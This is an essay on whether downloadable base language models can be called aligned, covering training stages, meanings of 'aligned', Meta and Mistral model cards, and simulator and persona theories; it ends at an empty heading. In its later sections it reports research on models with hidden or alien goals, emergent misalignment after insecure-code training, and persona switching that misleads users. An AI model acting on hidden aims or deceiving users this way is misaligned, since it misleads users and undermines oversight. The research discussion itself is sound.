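# Whether released base models can be called aligned

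## What is a released base model, and what could "aligned" mean when said of it?

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text and has had no further training to turn it into an assistant. Several developers, including Meta, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), release base models by letting anyone download the weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine what the model computes. People who work on AI safety call a system "aligned" when, roughly, it does or tries to do what the people concerned want. Today they mostly say it of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is less clear whether the word is useful for base models, partly because it has at least four meanings, and how well it fits a base model depends on which one is meant.

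### From raw text to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model over a huge corpus of web pages, books and code and repeatedly adjust its weights to reduce a penalty. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a quarter gives 1.39. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

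Developers start by training a model to predict text because predicting it well requires learning many other things. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), whose company makes Claude, point out that a model must learn something about multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. In their other example, a short story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference without knowing that he is after the same job. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them wants. The researchers use the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to predict in this way.

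Ai2's Olmo 3 family of models shows how much training comes before and after the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining uses a mix of 100 billion tokens that Ai2 chose to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. A last stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens extends the length of text the model can handle. Post-training then begins with instruction tuning on example requests and responses, continues with preference training on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. For the model with 32 billion parameters (weights), the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

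"Base" refers to a stage in a model's training, and a base model may have had more than pretraining. Marks and colleagues use the term only for models that have had just pretraining. Ai2 uses it for weights that have also been through midtraining, and it deliberately included some instruction data in the midtraining mix. The broader usage fits the files people actually download.

Developers differ in which stages they publish. Ettinger and colleagues note that the Chinese company Alibaba has released only the finished version of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, not the base model. Alibaba offers both for the smaller Qwen3 8B, as does Google for its Gemma 3 models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of base models with their tuned versions, also covers Ai2 and the Swiss Apertus project, which release a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Some developers also publish checkpoints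 from partway through base training. Ai2 released more than 500 of these for the first OLMo, one for every 1,000 training steps, according to *OLMo* (2024). "The base model" could then refer to any of several hundred sets of weights.

### One request, continued or answered

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, used the request "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" to show what was awkward about GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model. He told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that GPT-3 might well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the big bang. That is a good prediction, since a line like this often appears in a list of similar lines.

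Other continuations are just as reasonable. Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, points out that a prompt that looks like the start of a forum thread may get more of the thread. Here, that might be another parent replying that her daughter asked the same thing last week. If the line is in quotation marks inside a list in a Python file, the most likely continuation is a comma and another string. A chat model, which has been through post-training, gives a few short sentences about astronauts and a rocket.

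A base model that fails to answer a question may well still be able to answer it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a short piece of code and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 printed four options labelled A to D, as if the question came from a quiz. InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, explained the list. The team chose its prompts to illustrate this difference, and it reports that GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time. The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, the prompt is "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". The most probable next word is "Paris", so the model answers the question simply by continuing the text.

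Extending that trick produces a rough assistant. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* with fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two members of the team wrote them ad hoc. The software adds the user's request at the end as the human's next turn, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the text. When the model produces the marker for another human turn, the software stops it and shows the user the reply. Without the fourteen conversations, the model would be very unlikely to keep to the format.

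Prompting doesn't change the weights. The bare model gives P(X), the probability of a text X, and the prompted model gives P(X|C), the probability of X given the context C. Askell and colleagues contrast this with fine-tuning, using a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt will put a very high probability on 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list will not start by predicting 64, because fine-tuning changes the probabilities it gives to texts in general without supplying the list as the text to continue. They also describe context distillation, which moves a prompt into the weights by training a copy of the model until its predictions without the prompt match the original's predictions with it. Polite behaviour can therefore come from the prompt or from the weights, and a user who sees only the replies may be unable to tell which.

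Post-training makes the assistant the default. Developers choose a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and adjust the weights until the model writes the assistant's turns the way they want. Marks and colleagues call the character who speaks in those turns the Assistant and distinguish it from the model that generates it, much as one distinguishes a character in a story from its author. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals and values, but that doing the same for the model "may be fraught".

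### Four things that "aligned" can mean

Askell and colleagues remark that people often mean subtly different things when they call an AI system aligned. These meanings differ more obviously when the word is applied to base weights.

The most demanding meaning of "aligned" concerns a system's aims. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. Askell and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an agent's only desire is to see another agent's desires satisfied. Such an agent can still make mistakes, for instance because of a false belief, and be no less aligned. In this sense, only something that tries to do things can be aligned. Taken literally, Christiano's definition would make a bread knife misaligned, since a knife isn't trying to do what anybody wants.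 But his own example is a system that has bad aims, because it wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. People disagree about whether a base model resembles the paperclip system, the knife or neither. On the influential simulator view, a base model is only a rule for continuing text, and any aims belong to the characters in the text.

Someone who has just downloaded a model and asks whether it is aligned probably means something more modest: whether it will refuse to help build a bomb and otherwise behave acceptably. Askell and colleagues' formula for this is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and under "harmless" they include politely refusing to aid in a dangerous act. This meaning doesn't require inner aims, but it does require a request, a response, a standard for judging the response, and conduct that holds up by default, before the user has arranged anything. Base weights plainly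 lack such default conduct. The prediction penalty is lower for whichever continuation was more likely at that point in the corpus, whether that was a refusal or a recipe. Refusals are also hard to count. If the model follows a question about bombs with four more questions about bombs, it has neither helped nor refused, so the refusal rate will depend on how the tester scores such cases. A suitable prompt can draw refusals out of a base model, because the corpus contains characters who refuse, but those refusals are partly due to the prompt.

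OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes GPT-3 as not aligned with its users because it was trained to predict the next word, not to perform their tasks safely. Ouyang and colleagues call the language-modelling objective itself "misaligned". Both verdicts are sound relative to a particular target, the behaviour that customers wanted from a commercial product. If a developer instead sets out to make a good text predictor and succeeds, the model is aligned with that target because it does exactly what its developer intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the target should be fixed beforehand rather than inferred from the harm a system causes, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. That seems right, but it is hard to apply to base weights because the developer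 often doesn't know what they will be used for.

In a third sense, "aligned" describes how well a base model would behave if someone prompted it to play an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the spread of good and bad behaviour from which a base model draws when a prompt sets it to act as a given persona. Applying the term requires a persona, a prompt that sets it up, and some situations in which people can agree on the good choice and the bad one. Any base model that can sustain a dialogue has an alignment prior, so it is clearly meaningful to ask whether such a model is aligned in this sense, and the answer has to be measured model by model. Tice and colleagues say that the field's focus on post-training assumes pretraining leaves a fairly neutral substrate, to which values and habits are added later. If that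 assumption is right, base models would hardly differ in their alignment priors.

The persona in that definition matters because the same weights can continue text in the voice of a courteous assistant or in the voice of David, who answers Linda's request with a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim. A base model therefore has a separate alignment prior for each persona and, in practice, for each way of prompting for that persona.

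Lastly, a model can be aligned with people in the sense that it judges and chooses as they do. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines this formally. Let H be a person, A an AI system, and U the value that each places on an output. A is aligned with H over some domain if, for any two outputs y₁ and y₂ in it, U_H(y₁) > U_H(y₂) implies U_A(y₁) > U_A(y₂), meaning that A keeps H's order of preference. Although the definition refers to values, a base model can be tested against it without having aims, because its probabilities already rank any pair of continuations.

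A tester still has to decide how to rank the answers. Total probability penalises long answers, because each added token multiplies the total by a number below one. Askell and colleagues instead rank answers by log[P(a|q)/P(a)], which measures how much the question q raises the probability of the answer a. The tester also has to decide whose preferences count. Ouyang and colleagues aligned their model to the preferences of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say that no one can train a system that is aligned with everyone's preferences at once.

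Base weights can have this property for some group of people and some kind of question. They are trained on what people wrote, so it would be strange if they never matched people's choices. How closely a particular model matches them again has to be measured. But agreement with people doesn't guarantee good conduct. People lie, and a model that reproduces how often they lie is aligned with them in this sense but fails any ordinary standard of honesty.

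### The user supplies the rest

It is hard to call a released base model aligned in any of the four meanings, because whoever downloads the weights chooses the prompt, the persona and any later training. Each of these can change whether the model counts as aligned.

The developer of a chat model has already made these choices, at least as defaults, which a determined user can undo with some effort. A developer who keeps the weights and sells access has more control. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such a developer can restrict uses, watch for abuse and cut people off, and that harmful uses are hard to limit once a model is openly available. Released base weights come without the default behaviour or the supervision.

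Later training is the largest of the three choices. The list of public models in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) includes Zephyr 7B, which a team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, trained as an assistant from Mistral's base weights. Ai2 made several quite different models from a single Olmo 3 base. *Represented but misread* follows three of these lines: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that got reinforcement learning with no instruction tuning before it. If the three behaved differently when someone asked for help with a crime, it would be hard to say which one's behavior showed whether the base model was aligned.

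Whether a base model is aligned is a meaningful question, because two base models might get the same prompt, persona and later training and still behave differently. The difference would then have to come from the base weights, so it goes too far to say that weights are just material and only the finished system can be aligned or misaligned. But nobody can check the claim "this base model is aligned" until the speaker specifies the prompt, persona and further training.

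## What do developers say about the base models they publish?

Meta and the French company Mistral AI have both published base weights, and neither describes them as aligned in its documentation. Most of what they tell users is in model cards, the pages that accompany the weights and describe how the developer trained and tested the model and what it is for. The safety tests are the first place to look for how a base model will behave, but it is often hard to tell which model the developer tested.

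Four model cards show how much the coverage of base models varies. Meta's *Llama-3.1-8B* (July 2024) and *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* (April 2025) each cover a family of base and tuned models. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* covers a single base model in about a page. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (August 2026) belongs to an open release without a base model.

| Developer and model | Date | What the developer says of the base weights | Safety tests on the base weights | Safety instructions to users |
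|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | They "can be adapted" for generating text | Unclear: Meta describes many tests but not which version it ran them on | Test and tune for your own application, add filters, obey the use policy |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 2025 | They "can be adapted" for generating text | Unclear, except that the child-safety test used the post-trained model | Much the same |
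| Mistral AI, Mistral 7B | Undated | They have no "moderation mechanisms" | None reported | None |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Nothing, since the release has none | None reported | Test and tune for your own application, add guardrails |

### Which model did Meta test?

Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), each with a base and a tuned version, and describes all six models in one model card. According to the card, Meta trained the tuned versions "to align with human preferences for helpfulness and safety" and intends them for assistant-like chat. The base versions can be adapted for "a variety of natural language generation tasks", and the card gives almost no other information about their purpose.

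Meta's model card has a long section on responsibility and safety. Under a heading for the tuned models, Meta explains that it collected safety examples from human vendors and language models, included borderline and hostile prompts, and worked on the tone of refusals and on refusals of harmless requests. None of this applies to the base weights, which predate the safety training.

In the part about tests, the card's headings no longer separate the base and tuned versions. For common uses such as chatbots and coding assistants, Meta tested whole systems, in which a Llama model worked alongside Llama Guard 3, a second model that filters prompts and replies. It ran other tests for weaknesses tied to particular abilities, such as handling long texts. A red team, a group of specialists who attack a model to find its faults, tried to extract harmful information. Meta also studied whether "Llama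 3.1 models" could help someone plan an attack with chemical or biological weapons, and whether language models make people better at hacking. The card's paragraphs on these tests do not specify whether the model was base or tuned.

Most of the tests probably used tuned models. Chatbot tests need a model that can hold a conversation, and Meta used the red team's findings to improve its safety tuning data, which suggests that the team was attacking safety-tuned models. It is less clear which models the weapons and hacking studies used. One of them, on phishing messages aimed at particular people, lists its model as "Llama-3.1-405B". Meta uses that name for the base weights and adds "Instruct" for the tuned version, but here it may well be shorthand for the tuned version.

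Meta reported the capabilities of its base and tuned models in separate tables. The base table has twelve benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and none of them measures safety.

The Llama 4 card also leaves unclear which weights Meta tested. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a 2026 overview of the models' design and documentation, confirms that Meta released both models in the family, Scout and Maverick, as base and tuned checkpoints. Meta states that it ran all the reported tests on 16-bit weights and not on the compressed copies, but it doesn't state whether those were base or tuned weights. The exception is child safety, where a team of experts assessed "the post trained model". Meta also filtered the pretraining data as a first step against child-safety risk. This is the only safety measure in the card that clearly reached the base weights, and Meta reports no test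 of how it affected the base model. On hacking, Meta concludes that "Llama 4 models" don't plausibly enable catastrophic attacks, a verdict that on its face covers the base weights too.

Meta comes closest to calling its base models aligned in the Llama 3.1 model card, probably by accident. Near the end of the card, Meta writes that Llama 3.1 respects the dignity and autonomy of all users and that its core values are "openness, inclusivity and helpfulness". Earlier in the card, Meta describes Llama 3.1 as a collection that includes the base models. Taken literally, the passage therefore attributes values and respect for people to programs that continue text, but whoever wrote it was surely thinking of the assistant.

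The sample code has a similar slip. Under a sentence about conversational use, Meta gives the 8-billion-parameter base model the prompt "Hey how are you doing today?" A base model might reply, or it might carry on with the rest of somebody's email. The Llama 4 card has a more suitable example, in which the base model continues "Roses are red,". But above it on the same page, Hugging Face's own sample code puts a user's question about a photograph into a chat template. Many people will see such pages, since Hugging Face's counter shows nearly 1.6 million downloads of the Llama 3.1 8B base weights in a month.

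### "No moderation mechanisms"

Mistral AI is blunter, warning in its card for Mistral 7B that the model "is a pretrained base model and therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". The first tuned version has none either, and Mistral AI says so in nearly the same words in that model's card, *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v01*. The company describes the tuned model as a quick demonstration that the base weights are easy to fine-tune, and hopes to work with the community on getting it to respect guardrails.

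The "therefore" in the base model's card is misleading. Base weights lack post-training, but post-training doesn't automatically add moderation. A developer has to train the model for moderation or build moderation around it, and Mistral had not yet done so for either version.

The company also doesn't define "moderation mechanism". It could mean a separate filter like Llama Guard 3, or a habit of refusing that the model learned in training. The second seems likelier, since the company hopes the model itself will respect guardrails. Either way, the notice reports only that the mechanism is missing, and doesn't describe how the base model behaves when someone prompts it as an assistant. Two base models could both truthfully carry this notice even if one were much readier than the other to help with a crime. Tice and colleagues would describe this as a difference in alignment priors.

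Dell's model catalogue marks Mistral 7B as deprecated, but Microsoft's lists it as generally available. The Microsoft page, Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-v01*, still carries the warning word for word and, further down, gives sample code for using the model to answer questions.

Mistral has continued to publish base weights. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates how open models are, lists official base and tuned weights for Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, but found no information about the pretraining data. Mistral AI's card for the base weights is closer to advertising than the old notice was, crediting the model with image analysis, support for dozens of languages and "best-in-class performance".

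Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 14B Base 2512*, the card for a smaller base model, lists private chat and AI assistant deployments as use cases, along with fine-tuning. Meta, by contrast, recommends only its tuned models for chat. Mistral may have written the list for the whole Ministral family, since the card also has a table distinguishing the base models from the tuned ones. Still, someone who followed the list literally would give users a bare text predictor as their assistant.

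### What the licences do

Under the Llama 3.1 licence, Meta provides the weights "as is" and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate to use them. If a deployment went badly, the responsibility would therefore probably fall on whoever deployed the model. Someone who modifies the weights owns the modifications, but if they distribute a model trained from Llama, its name must begin with "Llama". The licence covers trained weights in general and does not distinguish between base and tuned models.

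The Llama 3.1 licence requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. They agree not to use the model for purposes that include terrorism, malware, illegal weapons and spam, and not to pass off its output as human. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms.

These rules govern people's conduct and could be the same however the weights behaved, so they are no evidence of alignment in any of its four meanings. Unlike a refusal, they don't change the model's output. Someone who ignores the policy and runs the weights on a private computer will get the same text as someone who has read it in full. Meta does collect some details before it allows a download, and for Llama 4 the form requires a full legal name and date of birth, which might deter a few people.

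The policy requires users to tell their own customers about any known dangers of their AI system. But the card reports no danger that Meta has clearly measured in the base weights, so a company that builds on them without testing them may not know of any dangers to disclose.

Meta tells developers to carry out safety testing and tuning suited to their use, and to add filters, before they deploy any application of Llama 3.1. The advice is the same for the base and tuned models, but following it takes much more work with the base model, because the developer has to do all of the safety training instead of adjusting what already exists.

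Mistral 7B is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Its model card contains no use policy or advice about testing, and the card's only safety documentation is a one-sentence notice.

### Open releases without a base model

Several recent releases avoid the problem by leaving out the base weights. Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta designed to run on personal computers. According to Kumari's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta trained it in three stages: pretraining, midtraining and post-training, so it must have had a base model at some point. Meta lists the files it released: the full-precision weights, two compressed versions, a small helper model that speeds up generation and an image encoder. The model card uses "base repo" only to mean the place where the full-precision weights are stored. Those weights have been through safety training, both on examples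 of correct behaviour and with a reward signal that penalised policy violations.

Meta gives no reason for leaving out the base model, but its next open release hints at one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, and explains that it had additional safety post-training because open weights raise considerations of their own. The announcement mentions no base version. It would be strange for a company that thinks open weights need extra safety training to publish a copy that has had none.

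Mistral seems to be moving in the same direction, though the evidence is less complete. Its *mistral small 4* download collection lists two compressed checkpoints and a small helper for speed, none of which is a base checkpoint. The collection describes a model that combines "instruct, reasoning and agentic skills".

Mistral Large 4, with about a trillion parameters, followed on 29 October 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* presents the download as an improved version of the model that customers had been trying in preview. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three more weeks of training had raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. *Mistral Large 4*, from the Austrian news site news.at, describes a standard version and a compressed one for Nvidia's latest chips but does not mention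 a base checkpoint. A news report could easily leave out that detail, so it is uncertain whether Mistral published one.

Safety is only one possible reason to withhold a base model. Base weights give competitors a good starting point for training a rival product, and Mistral clearly thinks about competitors, since news.at reports that anyone who wants to offer Large 4 to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence. There may also be little demand for base models, because most people who download a model for their laptop want something that works straight away. Alibaba might have withheld the base version of its larger Qwen 3 model for any of these reasons.

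Withholding the base model makes misuse only somewhat harder, since a determined user can train the refusals out of tuned weights. It also clearly hinders research, because outsiders with only the finished model can't tell how much of its good behaviour comes from post-training and how much was there before. At the other extreme, Ai2 released intermediate checkpoints of the first OLMo, which let outsiders follow a behaviour as it develops. A safety claim about a release like that would have to specify the checkpoint as well as the model.

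### Rules and outside ratings

European law doesn't obviously fill the gap. News.at, citing the European Commission, reports that providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025. Freely licensed models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took a very large amount of computation. This description doesn't distinguish between base and tuned models. The computation threshold could well apply to base weights, because most of the training can come before post-training, as it did for Olmo 3. It is unclear from Mistral's documents whether Large 4 counts as a systemic-risk model.

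People who rate openness distinguish base models from the models that users talk to. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.1* has separate entries for each model's training data and for each model's weights. It has only one entry for the model card, where the raters complain that Meta's card doesn't disclose the training process, and no entry for safety tests. A developer could do well on this index without testing its base weights for anything but capability.

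### When a card is silent

If a model card contains no safety test of the base weights, the developer may still have run one. Meta refers readers of the Llama 3.1 card to a separate research paper and a cybersecurity report for more detail, and a company may also run tests that it never publishes. Transparency ratings have the same limitation. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, gives Meta a 0 for identifying its five largest public datasets. Meta acknowledges in the Llama 4 card that it used public data, so the 0 means that it didn't name the datasets.

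Meta's silence about how its base models behave doesn't show that they behave badly, but it is slight evidence that Meta hadn't found them to be remarkably well behaved. Meta had the base weights, the test questions and the red team, and it published capability scores for the base models next to those for the tuned ones. It would have had good reason to report remarkably good behavior too. The evidence is only slight because tests for chatbots are hard to score on a model that may answer a question with more questions, and because a developer might reasonably not measure refusals before training the model to refuse.

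A worse mistake is to substitute the tuned model's results for missing base model results, though this can be legitimate depending on what the test measured. Results on knowledge tests carry over fairly well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, the largest Llama 3.1 base model scored 85.2% and its tuned version 87.3%, while the smallest base model scored 66.7% and its tuned version 69.4%. The gap was wider on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, where the largest base model scored 61.6% and its tuned version 73.3%. So if a tuned model can't help anyone make a weapon even when it answers as well as it can, the base model probably can't either without further training. That inference fails if the tuned model did badly because it refused to answer.

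A finished model's refusal rate is not evidence of how often its base model would refuse. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it has measured among open models. That figure is for the finished model, after Mistral had adjusted its safeguards, and a base checkpoint has had none of that training.

Meta has a good label for results it borrows from another model. In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta rates the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower. It marks both ratings as "inferred" because they come from Muse Spark 1.0, which is broadly the stronger model. Meta could have used the same label for the Llama base weights wherever it had tested only the tuned weights.

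## Does a base model have aims of its own that could be aligned or misaligned?

In the most demanding sense, a base model can be aligned or misaligned only if it is trying to do something. Meta's safety tests measure how a model behaves, so even running all of them on the base weights would not have shown whether the base models are trying to do anything. On the simulator view, which is the best known, a base model isn't trying to do anything.

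### Why prediction doesn't need aims

The pseudonymous writer janus set out the simulator view in a 2022 essay, and researchers at universities and AI companies have since built on it. The argument starts from the pretraining penalty, which doesn't depend on whether a statement is true or kind. A model's prediction for one word of a novel also doesn't change the rest of the novel, so training never rewards a prediction for its effects.

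The same weights also have to continue text by people who want opposite things. In the transcript of a public inquiry into a new runway, a campaigner wants to stop the runway and the airport's director wants to build it. A model that favoured the runway, and let this affect its predictions, would predict the campaigner's lines less well and get a higher penalty. Training therefore works against any preference that shows up in the predictions. More generally, a good predictor can predict characters with any aims, an idea janus called the "prediction orthogonality thesis". Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think the thesis is basically right.

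On this view, the aims belong to the characters. The campaigner's opposition to the runway explains the campaigner's lines but stops mattering when the director speaks, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Marks and colleagues compare such a model to the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without using people for any purpose.

The argument shows that a model can predict well without having any aims. It doesn't fully rule out aims in a network that predicts well, since an aim that never affected the network's predictions in training would not have increased its loss.

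### A sum over possible writers

The idea that one model can produce many characters has a simple mathematical form. Let x be the text so far, y a possible continuation and h a hypothesis about who is writing. Then

P(y|x) = Σₕ P(h|x) P(y|h,x)

P(h|x) is the probability that h is the writer, given the text so far, and P(y|h,x) is the probability that this writer would write y next. The sum runs over all candidate writers.

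Suppose someone on a car forum is selling a car with a failing gearbox and asks whether to tell the buyer. The next reply could come from an honest mechanic or a crooked dealer. Using invented numbers, suppose the model gives the mechanic a probability of 0.8 and the dealer 0.2. The mechanic would advise telling the buyer with probability 0.9, and the dealer with probability 0.1. The reply then advises telling the buyer with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

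Now suppose the reply opens with "I've sold dozens of these and nobody ever checks," and the dealer is sixteen times as likely as the mechanic to write that. The probabilities then swap, to 0.2 for the mechanic and 0.8 for the dealer. If the sentence doesn't change what either of them would advise, the chance of honest advice drops to 0.26.

Two base models could also differ here without either wanting anything. If another model gave the mechanic a probability of only 0.4 after the original question, 42% of its answers would advise honesty instead of 74%. The alignment prior that Tice and colleagues describe measures differences like this one.

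The formula is true of any probability distribution, so it can't show by itself that a network keeps track of possible writers. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested whether a network might do so, using a made-up encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements, each by a single author of a random type, and trained a small network to predict the articles without author labels.

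When the network generated its own articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. These shares were close to those in the training data, where the three types were equally common. A simple classifier could identify the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

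Andreas says this network as a whole is "Clearly not" an agent that means to communicate something, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. He adds that nobody should expect a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to have beliefs of its own. He accepts that language models have beliefs and goals in some contexts, in the same modest sense that a robot's planning software does.

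Real models are less tidy, as Andreas admits, but he describes one similar result. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. When they fixed the unit at an extreme value, the network wrote praise or complaints. It would be odd to explain this by the network's own opinions, since it would have to both like and dislike the same product.

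### No actor behind the parts

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to argue against the idea that a single actor with a private personality plays all of a model's characters. A person playing the game thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model that hasn't written an object down needn't have settled on one, because it can generate answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up and has the model generate its final answer several times, it will sometimes name different objects, all of which fit. Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work the same way. At any point in a conversation, many characters are compatible with the text so far, and each new line makes some of them less likely.

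They conclude that the simulator, meaning the base model together with the software that samples from it, has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense", and no beliefs, preferences or goals. On their account, when a user gets a chatbot to make threats, this shows only that the training text included people who make threats and that the model can continue text like theirs. It does not reveal the base model's true nature, though it can appear to.

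Shanahan and colleagues base this conclusion on a description of how language models work, not on tests for hidden goals, so it is more a recommended way of speaking than a finding. According to a later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), thinking of a model's behaviour as role play lets people use human terms for it "with a degree of impunity". They can say that a character wants revenge without saying that the model does. But Shanahan and colleagues also note that the distinction matters less once the text has real effects. If a character's threats go out as emails, they can harm the recipient whether or not anything behind the character wanted to send them.

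Some characters are much better defined than others. A model that continues a speech by Barack Obama can draw on many real ones. The Assistant, the subject of nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025), is less well defined because the transcripts in which it speaks often don't add up to a coherent character. Many characters would fit such transcripts, including some that behave well only while it suits them. A reader on the forum LessWrong takes nostalgebraist to argue that writing about misaligned AI affects which of these characters a model ends up with. In the formula, such writing would raise P(h|x) for a badly behaved h whenever the prompt involves an AI. The size of this effect has to be measured, and at least one other commenter who liked the essay doubted that discussing future alignment problems has much effect.

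### From many personas to one

The persona selection model extends this view to finished assistants. Marks and colleagues named it in February 2026 but did not claim the idea was new. On their account, pretraining teaches a model many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

The formula shows roughly how training could select a writer. When a developer trains a model on a reply y, the writers who were more likely to produce y gain probability, because P(h|x,y) is proportional to P(h|x)P(y|h,x). In the forum example, training on honest advice would raise the mechanic's probability from 0.8 to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. If the dealer gives dishonest advice with probability 0.9 and the mechanic with probability 0.1, training on dishonest advice would lower the mechanic's probability to about 0.31. Training on dishonest advice would probably also make the model's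 replies worse on other subjects, because a dealer who lies about gearboxes may well lie about other things.

Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain a result from Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then expressed a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into code without mentioning them is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. This fits the explanation, because a decent person might write insecure code on request.

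Other evidence also suggests that the Assistant comes partly from pretraining. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues found an internal direction associated with the Assistant in base models as well as tuned ones. Marks and colleagues also wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with a sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example from stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

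But Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all fine-tuning as updating the model's estimate of who is writing. Tuned models also have some internal features that their base models lack, which suggests that post-training adds at least a little that is new.

### Masks, switches and engines

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. They are particularly interested in where the assistant's agency comes from, and they describe a range of views. Agency here means roughly that the assistant prefers some future states to others, considers the consequences of actions and acts to bring about what it prefers.

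One popular view compares the model to a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own aims, which may be quite alien, and it plays the Assistant only because that serves them. In an unusual situation, it could stop playing the Assistant. The opposite view compares the model to an operating system or a neutral simulation engine. The Assistant is like a person inside the simulation, and all the aims belong to the Assistant.

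There could also be something between the two, such as a simple mechanism that selects which persona speaks. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could play Alice and have her lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone brings up the Olympics. Bob doesn't know what happened, so users would get a misleading answer even though no persona had lied.

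Some behavior of tuned models is evidence against a monster with steady aims. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, the model continued the request as if it were part of a programming notebook file. A base model might easily do the same. On the other hand, when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, even though nobody had addressed the Assistant. A pure predictor of internet text would probably have continued the list at least some of the time.

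All of these views are about assistants. For pretrained models, Marks and colleagues say the usual view is that the model is a neutral engine. They consider it especially extreme to think that even a pretrained model is an agent operating a predictor for its own ends, and they set that idea aside. So someone who thinks of Claude as a masked shoggoth may well believe that the shoggoth first appears in post-training. That is a reasonable place to look for it, because pretraining rewards only predictions, while reinforcement learning rewards outcomes. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour even in a network that has never seen any human examples, as it has with chess and Go.

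### The coin-flip test

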